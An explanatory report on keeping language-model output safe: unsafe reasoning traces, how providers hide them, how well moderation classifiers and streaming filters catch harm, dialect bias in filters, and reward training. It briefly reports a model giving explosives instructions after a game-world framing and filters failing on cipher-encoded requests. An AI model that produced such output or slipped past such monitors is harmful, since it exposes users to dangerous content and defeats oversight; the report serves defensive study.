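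It is uncommon for a model to produce an unsafe trace and a safe-looking answer, but the frequency varies a lot between models. *Chain of Risk* tested 15 models on about 41,000 prompts each, mainly from collections of harmful requests. Two model judges scored every trace and every answer from 1 to 5 on twenty safety principles, and a text counted as unsafe if its average score on any principle was 4 or more. The share of prompts with this combination ranged from 0.02% (about 8 prompts) for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to 3.05% (about 1,250) for the small model DeepMath-Zero-7B. It was 0.49% for Google's Gemini-Pro-3.1.

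Models also gave harmful answers after harmless-looking traces. One model, asked for recipes that might exist in the world of a video game, wrote such a trace and then gave instructions for explosives. Six of the 15 models produced this combination more often than an unsafe trace with a safe answer, so checking only the traces would not be enough either.

When a model's reasoning trace is harmful, its answer often is too. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models and scored the traces and answers with OpenAI's moderation classifier. Most traces were largely safe, but more harmful traces came with more harmful answers.

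#### Which products show traces

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *ReasoningShield* that almost all providers showed full traces to users. Anthropic and OpenAI do not show them now. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full trace, but the Claude 4 models returned only a summary. Anthropic's current developer guide, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw trace. Claude Fable 5.2 and other recent models hide even the summary unless the developer asks for it. This probably affects the figures in *Chain of Risk* for the two Claude models it tested, 0.08% and 0.09%, since the researchers would have received summaries and the raw traces may have contained more.

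OpenAI has a similar policy of giving developers a summary of a model's reasoning on request but not the raw text, according to *Reasoning models*. In ChatGPT, a separate model writes the summary and blocks harmful content. OpenAI can't enforce this policy for gpt-oss, its family of models that anyone can download and run, so *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) advises developers not to show users the raw reasoning because it might contain harmful content.

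DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, does return the trace. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes a field for the trace alongside the answer, so each company that builds on DeepSeek's models must decide whether to show the trace to its users.

#### How well moderation tools check traces

A company that shows traces could filter them first, but most filters are worse at judging traces than answers. Li and colleagues collected 800 answers and 800 traces from four commercial models. Three experts labelled them, and about half were unsafe. The researchers then ran six moderation tools and calculated an F1 score for each:

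$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where *P* is the share of flagged texts that really are unsafe and *R* is the share of unsafe texts that the tool flags. A perfect tool scores 100%.

They reported results for three of the four models, for a total of 18 comparisons. The tools did worse on traces in all 18, by 0.2 to 35.2 percentage points, with an average of 16. The largest drop was for the first version of LlamaGuard, a series of classifiers from Meta, which scored 42.1% on Grok-3's answers and 6.9% on its traces.

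The tools also scored poorly on answers. A tool that flagged everything would score about 67% on a collection that is half unsafe, and only one of the 36 scores was that high. Their mistakes were mostly failures to flag unsafe text, the error that leads to exposures.

Wu and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026, with 18 tools and 5,000 sets of a prompt, a trace and an answer in English or Chinese. The average F1 score was 75.8% on prompts, 70.5% on answers and 66.3% on traces. The gap between answers and traces was only about four points, which might suggest that the tools had improved. But the gap was also smaller for the five older tools that appear in both tests. (The 2025 figures here are averages over the three models.)

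| Tool | Answers, 2025 test | Traces, 2025 test | Answers, 2026 test | Traces, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-1 | 38.5% | 11.9% | 34.7% | 24.3% |
| LlamaGuard-2 | 43.1% | 28.4% | 63.4% | 63.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3 (8B) | 38.7% | 29.0% | 66.0% | 63.1% |
| LlamaGuard-4 | 41.6% | 23.7% | 62.9% | 50.7% |
| WildGuard | 62.2% | 42.5% | 69.9% | 59.6% |

For these five, the average drop was 18 points in 2025 and 7 in 2026, so much of the difference must come from the tests themselves. One likely reason is that two of the four models in the newer test had their refusals removed. Their unsafe traces would usually lead to unsafe answers. A trace that never turns towards a refusal is presumably easier to recognise as unsafe, since Li and colleagues found that a safe conclusion often misled the tools. Traces are also much longer than answers and contain many changes of direction.

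The best tool in the newer test, YuFeng-XGuard-8B from Alibaba, scored 84.3% on traces. It missed 14% of unsafe traces and flagged 16% of safe ones. When users disguised their requests with a cipher or a similar encoding, its score on traces fell to 39%.

Much of the weakness seems to come from training, since developers built most of these tools to judge prompts and answers rather than traces. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on 7,000 traces that scored 91.8% on traces from open models and 81.4% on those from commercial models. LlamaGuard-4, which is four times the size, scored 56.2% and 33.7%.

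These results also cast some doubt on Kim and Kumar's finding that most traces are safe. The OpenAI classifier they used scored between 3.5% and 52.3% on commercial models' traces in the 2025 test, and 60.7% on open models' traces, so it may well have missed some harmful traces.

### Output that users never see

Some harmful output, though not all, does no harm if users never see it. If software discards a sentence at once, and nobody reads it, stores it or acts on it, it is difficult to say whom the sentence could hurt.

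Kim and Kumar argue that harmful reasoning can be useful. A model that stops reasoning at the first alarming word will refuse many innocent requests, so they trained a small model to explore the harmful reading of a request before answering safely. On harmful prompts, the training gave separate rewards for harmful content in the reasoning trace and safety in the final answer. The reward for harmful content was capped at 0.3 to keep the model from overdoing it. In one example, the trace starts to plan blackmail, then changes course, and the model refuses the request. The trained model balanced safety and unnecessary refusals better than other open models of its size and type. It was also harder to manipulate by inserting harmful text at the start of its trace.

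This is a good argument for judging a model by its answers if the traces stay hidden. The same method would be a poor choice for a product that displays them. Text hidden from users can also cause harm in several ways.

**Moderators and annotators.** Somebody usually has to check that a filter works. The filter in the landlord's chatbot withholds 80 abusive replies a year. If employees review one in four of them, they see 20 a year, as many as the tenants do.

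Researchers who study harmful traces have to read them too. For *ReasoningShield*, three people labelled each of the 2,200 traces in the test set. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,018 harmful or partly harmful traces sentence by sentence. Eight annotators labelled 691 sentences in two groups of four, with every member of a group labelling the same sentences, for a total of 2,764 readings. A language model then labelled the full set of 56,931 sentences for $22.38. This spared people nearly all of the reading, but the researchers first needed human labels to give the model as examples.

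**Later disclosure.** Hidden text can become public long after a model writes it. A court might order a company to hand over its logs, or an intruder might steal them. Researchers also publish harmful text on purpose. The traces in *HarmThoughts* came from the training set of *ReasoningShield*, and anyone can now download them. Publication helps other researchers build better filters, but it also makes text written in a laboratory, for no user, permanently available. The share of stored text that people have seen can therefore rise from zero later.

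**Reuse as training data.** As the experiment with GPT-2 showed, a model trained on abusive text writes more of it. This happens whether or not a person ever read the training text. Wu and colleagues warn that people could use their collection to train harmful models, and they forbid such use, but a licence can't physically prevent it. DeepSeek deliberately makes its traces available for training. In the documentation for an earlier model, it told developers that they could "view, display, and distill" the model's traces, where distilling means training another model on them. If some of the traces are harmful, the new model may learn to write similar text in its answers, where users will see it.

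**Effects on later decisions.** A model writes its answer after its trace, so the trace is part of the text that determines the answer's probabilities. Li and colleagues express this as a sum over all possible traces:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{traces}} P(\text{answer} \mid \text{trace}, \text{prompt}) \times P(\text{trace} \mid \text{prompt})$$

Suppose that 2% of traces are unsafe, and that 60% of unsafe traces and 0.5% of safe traces lead to an unsafe answer. Then about 1.7% of all answers are unsafe (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.005), and 71% of those come from unsafe traces. Hiding every trace would not change the 1.7%.

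A model's reasoning can influence more than one answer. When a developer's software continues a conversation with Claude, it sends back an encrypted copy of the earlier reasoning. Anthropic's servers decrypt the copy and use it to rebuild the prompt, even if neither the developer nor the user has seen the text. OpenAI recommends something similar when a model uses tools, such as a search engine or a booking system, so that the model can continue its reasoning between steps. gpt-oss can call a tool from inside its reasoning trace, and so act before it writes an answer that anyone could check.

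The landlord's classifier has the same problem. If it generates a trace calling the tenant a liar and then returns "routine", hiding the trace protects her from the insult, but she still has no heating. Hiding the trace also conceals the best evidence of why she was put at the back of the queue.

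## Filtering training data, requests and replies

A filter checks text and removes, blocks or redirects any that looks harmful. Developers can place filters at four points.

| Filter | What goes in | The decision | What happens on a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data filter | A document collected for pretraining | Whether the model should learn from it | The developer drops the document or cuts part of it |
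| Request filter | The user's message, sometimes with the earlier conversation | Whether the request is harmful | The product refuses, or passes the request to a better check |
| Word blocklist | The probabilities for the next token | Which tokens would complete a forbidden word | Those tokens get a probability of zero, and the model writes something else |
| Output filter | The prompt and all or part of the reply | Whether the reply is harmful | The product withholds, stops or replaces the reply, or sends it to a reviewer |

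### Training data

Developers can remove abusive text from the training data before training. But according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most pretraining relies on simple rules, such as lists of web addresses or swear words, that catch only a small amount of harmful content. OpenAI used lists like these for GPT-2, and many toxic documents still got through.

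According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed sexual material, sensitive personal information and near-duplicate text before pretraining, then did a separate round of safety training afterwards. They plan to add filters aimed at individual harms.

Stricter filtering can keep a dangerous ability out of a model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights. The ability stayed suppressed through up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of training meant to restore it. Removing an ability from a finished model seems less durable, since Orgad and colleagues did this by deleting weights and fine-tuning largely undid the effect.

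Filtering is less promising against abuse, because abuse requires no special knowledge. A model trained on text about tenants and text about parasites has the words to call a tenant a parasite. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that image generators still produced unsafe images when the training set contained none that the filter classified as unsafe. In a test with real instead of synthetic training images, the unsafe rate was 23.1%. The paper attributes this to the generators combining individually safe images into unsafe ones. Later fine-tuning on only safe images made the problem worse. Text may behave differently, but the argument about combining harmless parts applies at least as well to words.

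Removing harmful text from training data can also make a model less safe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that harmful pretraining data sometimes improves a system's safety and sometimes reduces it. *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) offers a possible reason for the improvement. A model that has seen very little abuse may not have learned how to respond to it, and may just quote the user's abuse back.

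### Requests

A request filter reads the user's message before the model answers. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one that returns a verdict, the main category of harm, a confidence score and any other categories that apply. A product using the filter could, for example, block an obvious request for help with a cyberattack but send a borderline question about regulated advice to a larger classifier or a person.

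The request alone is often not enough to decide whether to block it, and the decision depends partly on how much one trusts the model to answer safely. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of classifiers from Alibaba, found that test collections disagree more about which requests are harmful than about which replies are. Some tend to label borderline requests as safe because the reply may well be harmless, while others label them as harmful so that they can be blocked before the model replies.

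Alibaba responded by adding a third label, "controversial", that each product can treat as safe or unsafe. On a collection called ToxicChat, the version with 4 billion weights had an F1 score of 69.5% when it treated controversial requests as unsafe and 82.8% when it treated them as safe. On another collection, Aegis, it scored 90.8% when it treated them as unsafe and 76.3% when it treated them as safe. The classifier was the same each time, so an F1 score partly measures whether the classifier's policy matches the test's.

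A request filter also can't catch harm that first appears in the reply. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of an innocent question about how toxic a pesticide is. The reply starts out fine but several paragraphs later gives instructions for making the substance.

### Word blocklists

A blocklist acts while the model is writing. Before the software picks each token, it sets the probability of any token that would complete a forbidden word to zero, then rescales the others to sum to 1. In the earlier example about the new neighbours, putting "scum" on the list would raise "very" from 0.50 to 0.505 and "kind" from 0.30 to 0.303, and the user would not notice the change.

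A blocklist guarantees that the listed words won't appear, but not much else. The model could still call the neighbours stupid, or write that somebody should drive them out of the street. The blocklist also ignores context, so it blocks a slur in a history lesson as well as in an insult.

Asking a model to avoid certain words is much less reliable than using a blocklist. *Adaptive Content Restriction for Large Language Models via Suffix Optimization* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested small models on prompts that naturally called for a particular term, such as a company's name, with an instruction to leave it out. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, avoided all the listed terms in 1% of its replies without the instruction, 18% when the instruction came before the prompt and 46% when it came after. A blocklist would keep the terms out of every reply, although some replies might not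 make sense.

### The 2020 comparison on GPT-2

Gehman and colleagues used the half-sentences from *RealToxicityPrompts* to compare a blocklist with several other ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. Two of the methods involved more training. One was the extra training on non-toxic documents described earlier. For the other, they trained GPT-2 on documents marked as toxic or non-toxic, then put the non-toxic marker at the start of each prompt.

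The remaining methods did not change GPT-2's weights. Besides the blocklist of swear words and slurs, the researchers tried a vocabulary shift, which raises the probability of tokens associated with non-toxic text without banning any. They also tried PPLM, a form of gradient steering. Before the software picks each token, PPLM uses a classifier to find small changes to the model's internal state that would make the text less toxic, then applies them.

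| Method | Toxic text at least once, non-toxic prompts | Toxic text at least once, toxic prompts | Tries per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 88% | 25 |
| Non-toxic marker | 44% | 84% | 25 |
| Blocklist | 43% | 81% | 25 |
| Vocabulary shift | 39% | 80% | 25 |
| Training on non-toxic text | 23% | 59% | 25 |
| PPLM | 17% | 49% | 10 |

PPLM looks like the winner, but it had only 10 tries per prompt, because each continuation took 14 seconds instead of 0.2. It also ran on only a tenth of the prompts. If every non-toxic prompt had the same chance of producing toxic text on each try, the figure for 25 tries would be

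$$1-(1-0.17)^{25/10} \approx 0.37$$

Differences between prompts can only lower this estimate, and extra tries can't take it below 17%, so the true figure must be between 17% and 37%. PPLM may therefore have done worse than training on non-toxic text, which scored 23% and added no time to each reply.

The blocklist worked as intended but did little to reduce toxic output, because text can be toxic without swear words. After the list blocks a swear word, the model still continues the same hostile sentence. If all non-toxic prompts were equally risky, the drop from 48% to 43% would mean that the chance of toxic text per try fell from about 2.6% to 2.2%. No method was reliable, since every model in the study, including the modified ones, wrote at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more for each of 327 prompts.

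### Errors on a million replies

An output filter can take meaning and context into account, which a blocklist can't, but it can still miss harmful replies and block harmless ones. If harmful replies are rare enough, most of the replies that even a very accurate filter blocks are harmless.

Suppose a chatbot writes a million replies and 100 of them are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of harmful replies and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless ones. (The numbers are invented.)

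| | Harmful replies | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | about 5,000 |
| Shown | 5 | about 994,900 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

The filter lets five harmful replies through and blocks roughly 5,100 replies, fewer than one in fifty of which are harmful. Most test sets would hide this problem because they contain a far higher share of harmful replies than real traffic does. This filter would have an F1 score of 97% on a test set where half the replies were harmful, but less than 4% on the chatbot's own traffic.

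A stricter threshold would catch some of the 5 missed harmful replies but block thousands more harmless ones. A second check on the flagged replies is usually better, since there are few enough of them to use a slower, more accurate classifier. Suppose the second check also catches 95% of harmful replies, wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones it sees, and makes errors independently of the first. It would cut false alarms from 5,000 to 50 but raise the number of missed harmful replies from 5 to about 10.

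Anthropic made a change of this kind. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%. To calculate the added computation, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) counted the tokens that the classifiers would have to read in 1,000 real exchanges. The classifiers generated only one token for each request and none for each reply.

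*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the newer system. A check that takes very little computation monitors every exchange as the model writes and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. The whole system refuses 0.05% of real requests, and Anthropic puts the added computation at about 1%. Some of the refused requests are presumably harmful, so the false alarm rate must be lower than 0.05%. Misses are much harder to measure in real traffic, because nobody labels the harmful replies that get through.

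Output filters don't necessarily drive users away. Lu and colleagues, who worked for the chatbot company Chai Research, assigned new users to different versions of a chatbot and counted how many came back after 30 days. A model trained on users' edits to its replies kept 27.6% more users than a basic version of the chatbot, and 34.5% more when an output filter was added.

The model trained on filtered edits was less popular, with a gain of only 20.6%, but its replies were safer. It scored 70.2% on an automatic measure where 100% is safest, compared with 62.2% for the model with an output filter. The study covered one entertainment app, whose users may want different things from a chatbot than, say, patients do.

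### Checking a reply while the model writes it

Most chatbots show a reply as they write it, so a filter that needs the whole reply either makes the user wait or flags harmful text after the user has seen it. A streaming filter checks the text after each new token and can stop the reply midway. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a streaming filter that runs alongside the model. It also describes a dataset for training the filter, with 29,000 prompts and replies and a label on every token.

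The beginning of a reply is often ambiguous. Lenin and colleagues give the example of a reply that begins with what one would first need to synthesise a compound, which might continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. If the filter stops the reply at once, students lose a harmless explanation, but if it waits until there is enough text to classify the reply with confidence, the user may already have the procedure.

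The streaming version of Qwen3Guard looks for the point at which the text so far has become unsafe. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, instead trained a filter called StreamGuard to predict where the reply is heading. For each partial reply in the training data, they had four models write four continuations each, and a classifier scored all 16 for harm. StreamGuard then learned to predict the average score:

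$$\hat v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{m=1}^{16} \text{harm}(\text{partial reply} + \text{continuation}_m)$$

If 12 of the continuations score 1 and the other four score 0, the target is 0.75, even if the partial reply contains nothing harmful yet.

Kavumba and colleagues tested both filters on 813 harmful replies and on harmless replies that resemble answers to dangerous requests. These are the results for the 8-billion-weight versions, with controversial text counted as unsafe.

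| Filter | Stopped on time | Stopped late | Missed | False alarms on harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

StreamGuard missed fewer harmful replies without raising more false alarms. But a detection counts as "on time" if it comes by the end of the sentence in which the harm begins, so the user may still see a whole harmful sentence. Stopping the reply there prevents most of the harm from a ten-step recipe, but may prevent none of the harm from an insult.

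The researchers also tried training StreamGuard on the worst of the 16 scores instead of the average. This version stopped 95.1% of the harmful replies on time, but its false alarm rate rose to 6.8%.

#### When the filter judges only the prompt

HaloGuard 2.0, a small streaming filter, gives every token a probability $p_t$ that the reply so far is unsafe. It raises an alarm at the first token where

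$$p_t \ge 0.975 \quad\text{or}\quad \min(p_{t-1}, p_t) \ge 0.70$$

One very suspicious token triggers the filter, and so do two fairly suspicious ones in a row. The scores 0.10, 0.72, 0.40, 0.75, 0.81 would therefore trigger it at the fifth token. Depending on the product, the system can then stop the reply, replace the rest, or let the model finish and send the reply to a reviewer.

The first version of the HaloGuard 2.0 filter mostly judged the request and largely ignored the reply. In its training data, 98% of the harmful replies were harmful from the first token, so the filter could do well by judging the prompt alone. Lenin and colleagues showed the problem by testing it on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one harmful. It judged both replies correctly in only 13.9% of the pairs. This meant it could block a refusal as readily as a harmful answer.

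To fix this, they trained a copy of the filter on 106,043 more replies, including matched pairs. About half of the harmful replies began harmlessly. They then averaged the weights of the original filter and the copy. Across six test collections with 12,347 replies, false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912, and the average F1 score rose from 72.8% to 83.6%.

This score is probably somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the new training examples partly by studying the filter's mistakes on the same six collections. They did, however, remove copies and near-copies of the test replies.

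#### Accuracy and speed of recent filters

Averages also conceal large differences between kinds of text. HaloGuard 2.0 had these error rates on three of its six test collections:

| Test collection | Harmful replies missed | False alarms on harmless replies |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest-Response | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| WildGuardTest | 30.1% | 4.9% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 7.9% | 27.0% |

At the WildGuardTest error rates, the chatbot with a million replies would show 30 of its 100 harmful replies and block about 49,000 harmless ones. Real traffic should be easier to filter, since these test collections deliberately include difficult cases. Lenin and colleagues also reviewed 3,107 apparent mistakes by an intermediate version of the filter and judged that 19.4% involved wrong labels in the test and 18.1% involved disagreements about what should count as harmful.

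Recent filters have fairly similar average scores. On the same six collections, HaloGuard 2.0 and the largest full-reply version of Qwen3Guard both had F1 scores of 83.6%, although HaloGuard has a tenth as many weights. StreamGuard scored 81.9% and the streaming version of Qwen3Guard scored 80.4%, so checking replies as they were being written lowered Qwen3Guard's score by about three points.

Streaming filters also have to keep up with the model. Kavumba and colleagues measured decision times of 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds for several filters. In every pairing of filter and model they tested, the filter was fast enough to decide before the next token appeared, though the slowest had almost no time to spare.

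HaloGuard's advertised checking time of 0.37 milliseconds per token is the 23.7 milliseconds it takes to check 64 replies together, divided by 64. Each reply's result still takes the full 23.7 milliseconds. If the chatbot writes faster than one token every 23.7 milliseconds, it must slow down or show text that the filter hasn't checked.

### The cost to dialect speakers and minority groups

Filters and steering methods learn from human ratings, and can penalise a way of speaking that the raters misjudged. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured this using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

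$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)^{-1/n}$$

A perplexity of 62 means the model predicts each token about as well as if it were choosing among 62 equally likely tokens. The researchers used non-toxic tweets in African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, and equivalent tweets in what they call white-aligned English. They also used non-toxic tweets that mentioned minority groups. They tested PPLM, further training on non-toxic text, and GeDi, which steers a model by combining its probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text.

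| Model | White-aligned English | African American English | Mentions of minority groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 62 | 193 | 129 |
| With training on non-toxic text | 156 | 540 | 425 |
| With PPLM | 133 | 425 | 555 |
| With mild GeDi steering | 95 | 328 | 384 |

GPT-2 was already 3.1 times worse on African American English before any treatment, and at these settings the ratio between the dialects rose only slightly, to between 3.2 and 3.5. As GeDi's steering grew stronger, the ratio rose from 3.1 to 3.9, 11.1, 25.9 and finally 384.5. The highest figure is an extreme case, although GeDi's default setting is stronger still.

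Even at mild settings, the models performed worse on tweets that mention minority groups. Under PPLM, perplexity on these tweets rose by a factor of 4.3, twice the increase for white-aligned English.

An output filter doesn't change a model's perplexity, but it can affect what users see. Xu and colleagues tested a filter that took ten continuations from GPT-2 and returned the least toxic. Crowdworkers compared output from this filter and from the steered models with ordinary GPT-2 output. Every method did worse on prompts in African American English than on other prompts. Xu and colleagues blame the training data, because crowdworkers unfamiliar with the dialect often rate it as toxic, and because a lot of abusive text mentions the groups it attacks.

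The problem with mentions of minority groups has persisted. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four training data filters and three moderation classifiers on sentences from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. They compared how often each system flagged mentions of different groups among the 72,659 sentences that at least one training data filter had flagged.

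| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama-Guard-3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The sentences differed in more than the group they mentioned, so some of the gap may reflect the pages they came from. If pornographic sites mention women and transgender people more often, even a fair filter would flag sentences about them more often. The bias also isn't universal, since a list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than sentences about cisgender people. This was because the list contained few slurs aimed at transgender people.

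Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those the classifiers flagged, including advertisements by sex workers and partisan political claims. The researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure is not a false alarm rate for ordinary use. The students were also deciding what a model should learn from, whereas the classifiers normally judge messages in a conversation.

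Relabelling training data to reduce false alarms can make a filter miss more harmful replies. When Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline replies as safe, the false alarm rate halved, but the share of harmful replies the filter caught fell by 17 percentage points, apparently because it had started to treat whole topics as safe. They now pair every safe reply in their corrective data with a harmful reply to the same prompt. Alibaba used a similar method for requests, matching "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake". But its filter, Qwen3Guard, still flagged mentions of transgender people much more often than mentions of cisgender people, so the pairs would probably need to cover groups and dialects as well as topics.

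## Further training to make harmful text less likely

Further training makes the model write fewer harmful replies, which leaves fewer for an output filter to catch. Developers usually start by fine-tuning the model on good answers. They then have it write its own replies, and they reward the better ones.

### Imitating chosen answers

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same procedure as pretraining, but on a small set of prompts with good answers. Somebody writes or selects the answers.

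Suppose the landlord's chatbot sometimes insults tenants who send angry messages, and the developer trains it on a few hundred polite answers to such messages. The training makes the polite answers more likely, and insults become less likely only because the probabilities of all possible replies must sum to 1. The examples don't mark insults as bad, so a good reply that doesn't resemble the examples may lose just as much probability.

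*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, a 2021 paper from OpenAI, showed that fine-tuning on a small number of examples can make a difference. Solaiman and Dennison chose eight sensitive topics, wrote down the position they wanted GPT-3 to take on each, and fine-tuned it on 80 questions and answers. Seventy of the questions covered broad subjects such as history and science, and ten covered topics that the model had handled badly, such as "What makes a person beautiful?" A professional writer wrote the answers, each 40 to 340 words long, so the full set had at most about 27,000 words. By comparison, Gehman and colleagues had used about 150,000 documents to train on non-toxic text.

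For comparison, Solaiman and Dennison trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. Each model then answered 40 new questions on the sensitive topics three times. At every size from 125 million to 175 billion weights, the models trained on the 80 examples had lower average toxicity scores than the originals. Human raters, who didn't know which model had written which answer, also found that these models' answers matched the intended positions better. The control models' toxicity scores fell in between, so training on good prose alone helped a little. The largest model improved the most, and its accuracy on most tests of general ability stayed within 1% of the original's.

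All the test questions targeted known weaknesses, so the results are weak evidence of how the models handle ordinary requests. The training also replaced some biases with others. The original models' most common words for describing women included "Mom", "Breasts" and a slur. The fine-tuned models favoured "Independent", but also "Tomboy".

### Learning from preferences

It is often easier to say which of two replies is better than to write an ideal one. In preference training, the model writes several replies to the same prompt, and a person or another model picks the best or ranks them. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any reply a score called a reward, *r*. Under the usual rule, the probability that a judge prefers reply A to reply B is

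$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

so a reply that scores 2 points higher should win 88% of the time.

The language model then writes new replies, and the reward model scores them. Training raises the probability of replies that score above the average for their prompt and lowers the probability of those that score below it. Because the model's own bad replies are part of the training, this can push down an insult directly. (Some methods skip the reward model and train on the pairs of replies themselves.)

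Rewards alone can produce nonsense. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, trained a very small model to complete "This man is a" with two tokens that a toxicity classifier would rate as harmless. It ended up writing "contributor contributor" and "member member". Developers usually prevent this with a penalty for drifting from the original model, so that training maximises

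$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, p_{\text{old}})$$

Here *D* is the average of log(*p*new/*p*old) over the new model's replies, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and β sets how strongly the new model is penalized for differing from the old one. When the researchers added a strong penalty of this kind, the model's completions included "good man" and "college professor".

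#### What the ideal solution looks like

One can work out exactly which model would maximise this. Define

$$p^*(\text{reply}) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{old}}(\text{reply})\, e^{r/\beta}$$

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$-\beta\, D(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, p^*) + \beta \log Z$$

The last term doesn't depend on the new model, and *D* is never negative, so the best possible model is *p*\*. Each reply's new probability is then proportional to its old probability times exp(*r*/β).

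Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of 1%, and its reward is 5β lower than that of every other reply. Its new probability is

$$\frac{0.01 \times e^{-5}}{0.99 + 0.01 \times e^{-5}} \approx 0.000068$$

or about 0.007%. The table shows what other reductions in reward would do.

| Reduction in reward | New probability | Expected number in a million replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10,000 |
| β | 0.37% | 3,700 |
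| 5β | 0.0068% | 68 |
| 10β | 0.00005% | 0.5 |

The probability falls very quickly but never reaches zero, because exp(−*k*) is positive for every finite *k*. Reward training with a finite penalty can therefore make a reply rare but not impossible, whereas a blocklist can rule out a particular word entirely.

The formula also shows that harmful text the reward model misses can become slightly more common. Suppose the 1% consists of 0.5% insults and 0.5% politely worded advice to relight a boiler despite a smell of gas. If the reward model lowers the reward for the insults by 5β but scores the advice as highly as a good answer, the insults almost vanish and the advice rises from 0.5% to 0.5025%.

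Real training only approximates this solution. It changes weights that all replies share, and it stops after a limited number of steps.

### Finding rare harmful replies to train on

Reward training is particularly ineffective against rare bad replies, because it directly lowers the probability of a bad reply only when the model writes that reply during training. A reply with a probability of 0.0068% would appear about once in 15,000 attempts at the same prompt. As the model improves, it therefore produces fewer bad replies for the training to correct.

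Zhao and colleagues tried to solve this with a method called RePULSe, which trains a second model to write bad replies. Its target is to write each reply with a probability proportional to

$$p(\text{reply}) \times e^{-\gamma r}$$

where *p* is the main model's probability and γ is a positive number that sets how strongly to favour low rewards. Suppose the main model writes an insult with a reward of −3 once in a thousand times and a good answer with a reward of 3 otherwise. With γ = 2, the second model should write the insult 99.4% of the time. The training then lowers the main model's probability of writing these replies, while ordinary reward training continues alongside to maintain its general quality.

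In the two-token experiment, an output counted as bad if it contained any of 19 listed tokens, mostly swear words. The outputs were so short that the researchers could calculate the total probability of a bad one exactly. This probability fell quickly and then levelled off under ordinary reward training, but with RePULSe it kept falling to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

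They also tested models with 135 million and 1 billion weights, using 20,000 training prompts that mixed ordinary requests with ones meant to provoke harmful replies. RePULSe achieved a better tradeoff between average performance and the frequency of bad replies than the other methods, with half as many updates to the main model. It made fewer updates because the researchers gave every method the same number of sampled replies, and RePULSe used half of them for the second model. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack with specially optimised text at the end of a prompt, though this test used only ten prompts.

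The study is promising, but its models were tiny by current standards. For the larger one, the researchers sampled 10,000 replies in each of five runs, far too few to measure the one-in-a-million failures that motivated the work. They also counted a reply as bad only if the reward model scored it very low, so both the training and the test could miss harmful replies that were politely worded. The second model also creates a risk, because a large, capable model trained to write harmful replies would be dangerous if somebody stole it.

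RePULSe also gives up some average score to make bad replies less likely. With a drift penalty, the model with the best average score still writes some bad replies, so a model that writes fewer must have a lower average score. Zhao and colleagues accept this and try to keep the drop as small as possible.

### Setting the balance between help and harm

A reward model gives each reply a single number, which does not show how much weight helpfulness, caution, politeness and other qualities received. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) instead calculated the reward as a weighted sum of scores on separate criteria. They derived 329 criteria from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude, a long description of how the model should behave. The criteria include whether a reply overstates its certainty or makes a harmful act easier. The experiments used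 89 of them, and a language model scored each reply on every criterion.

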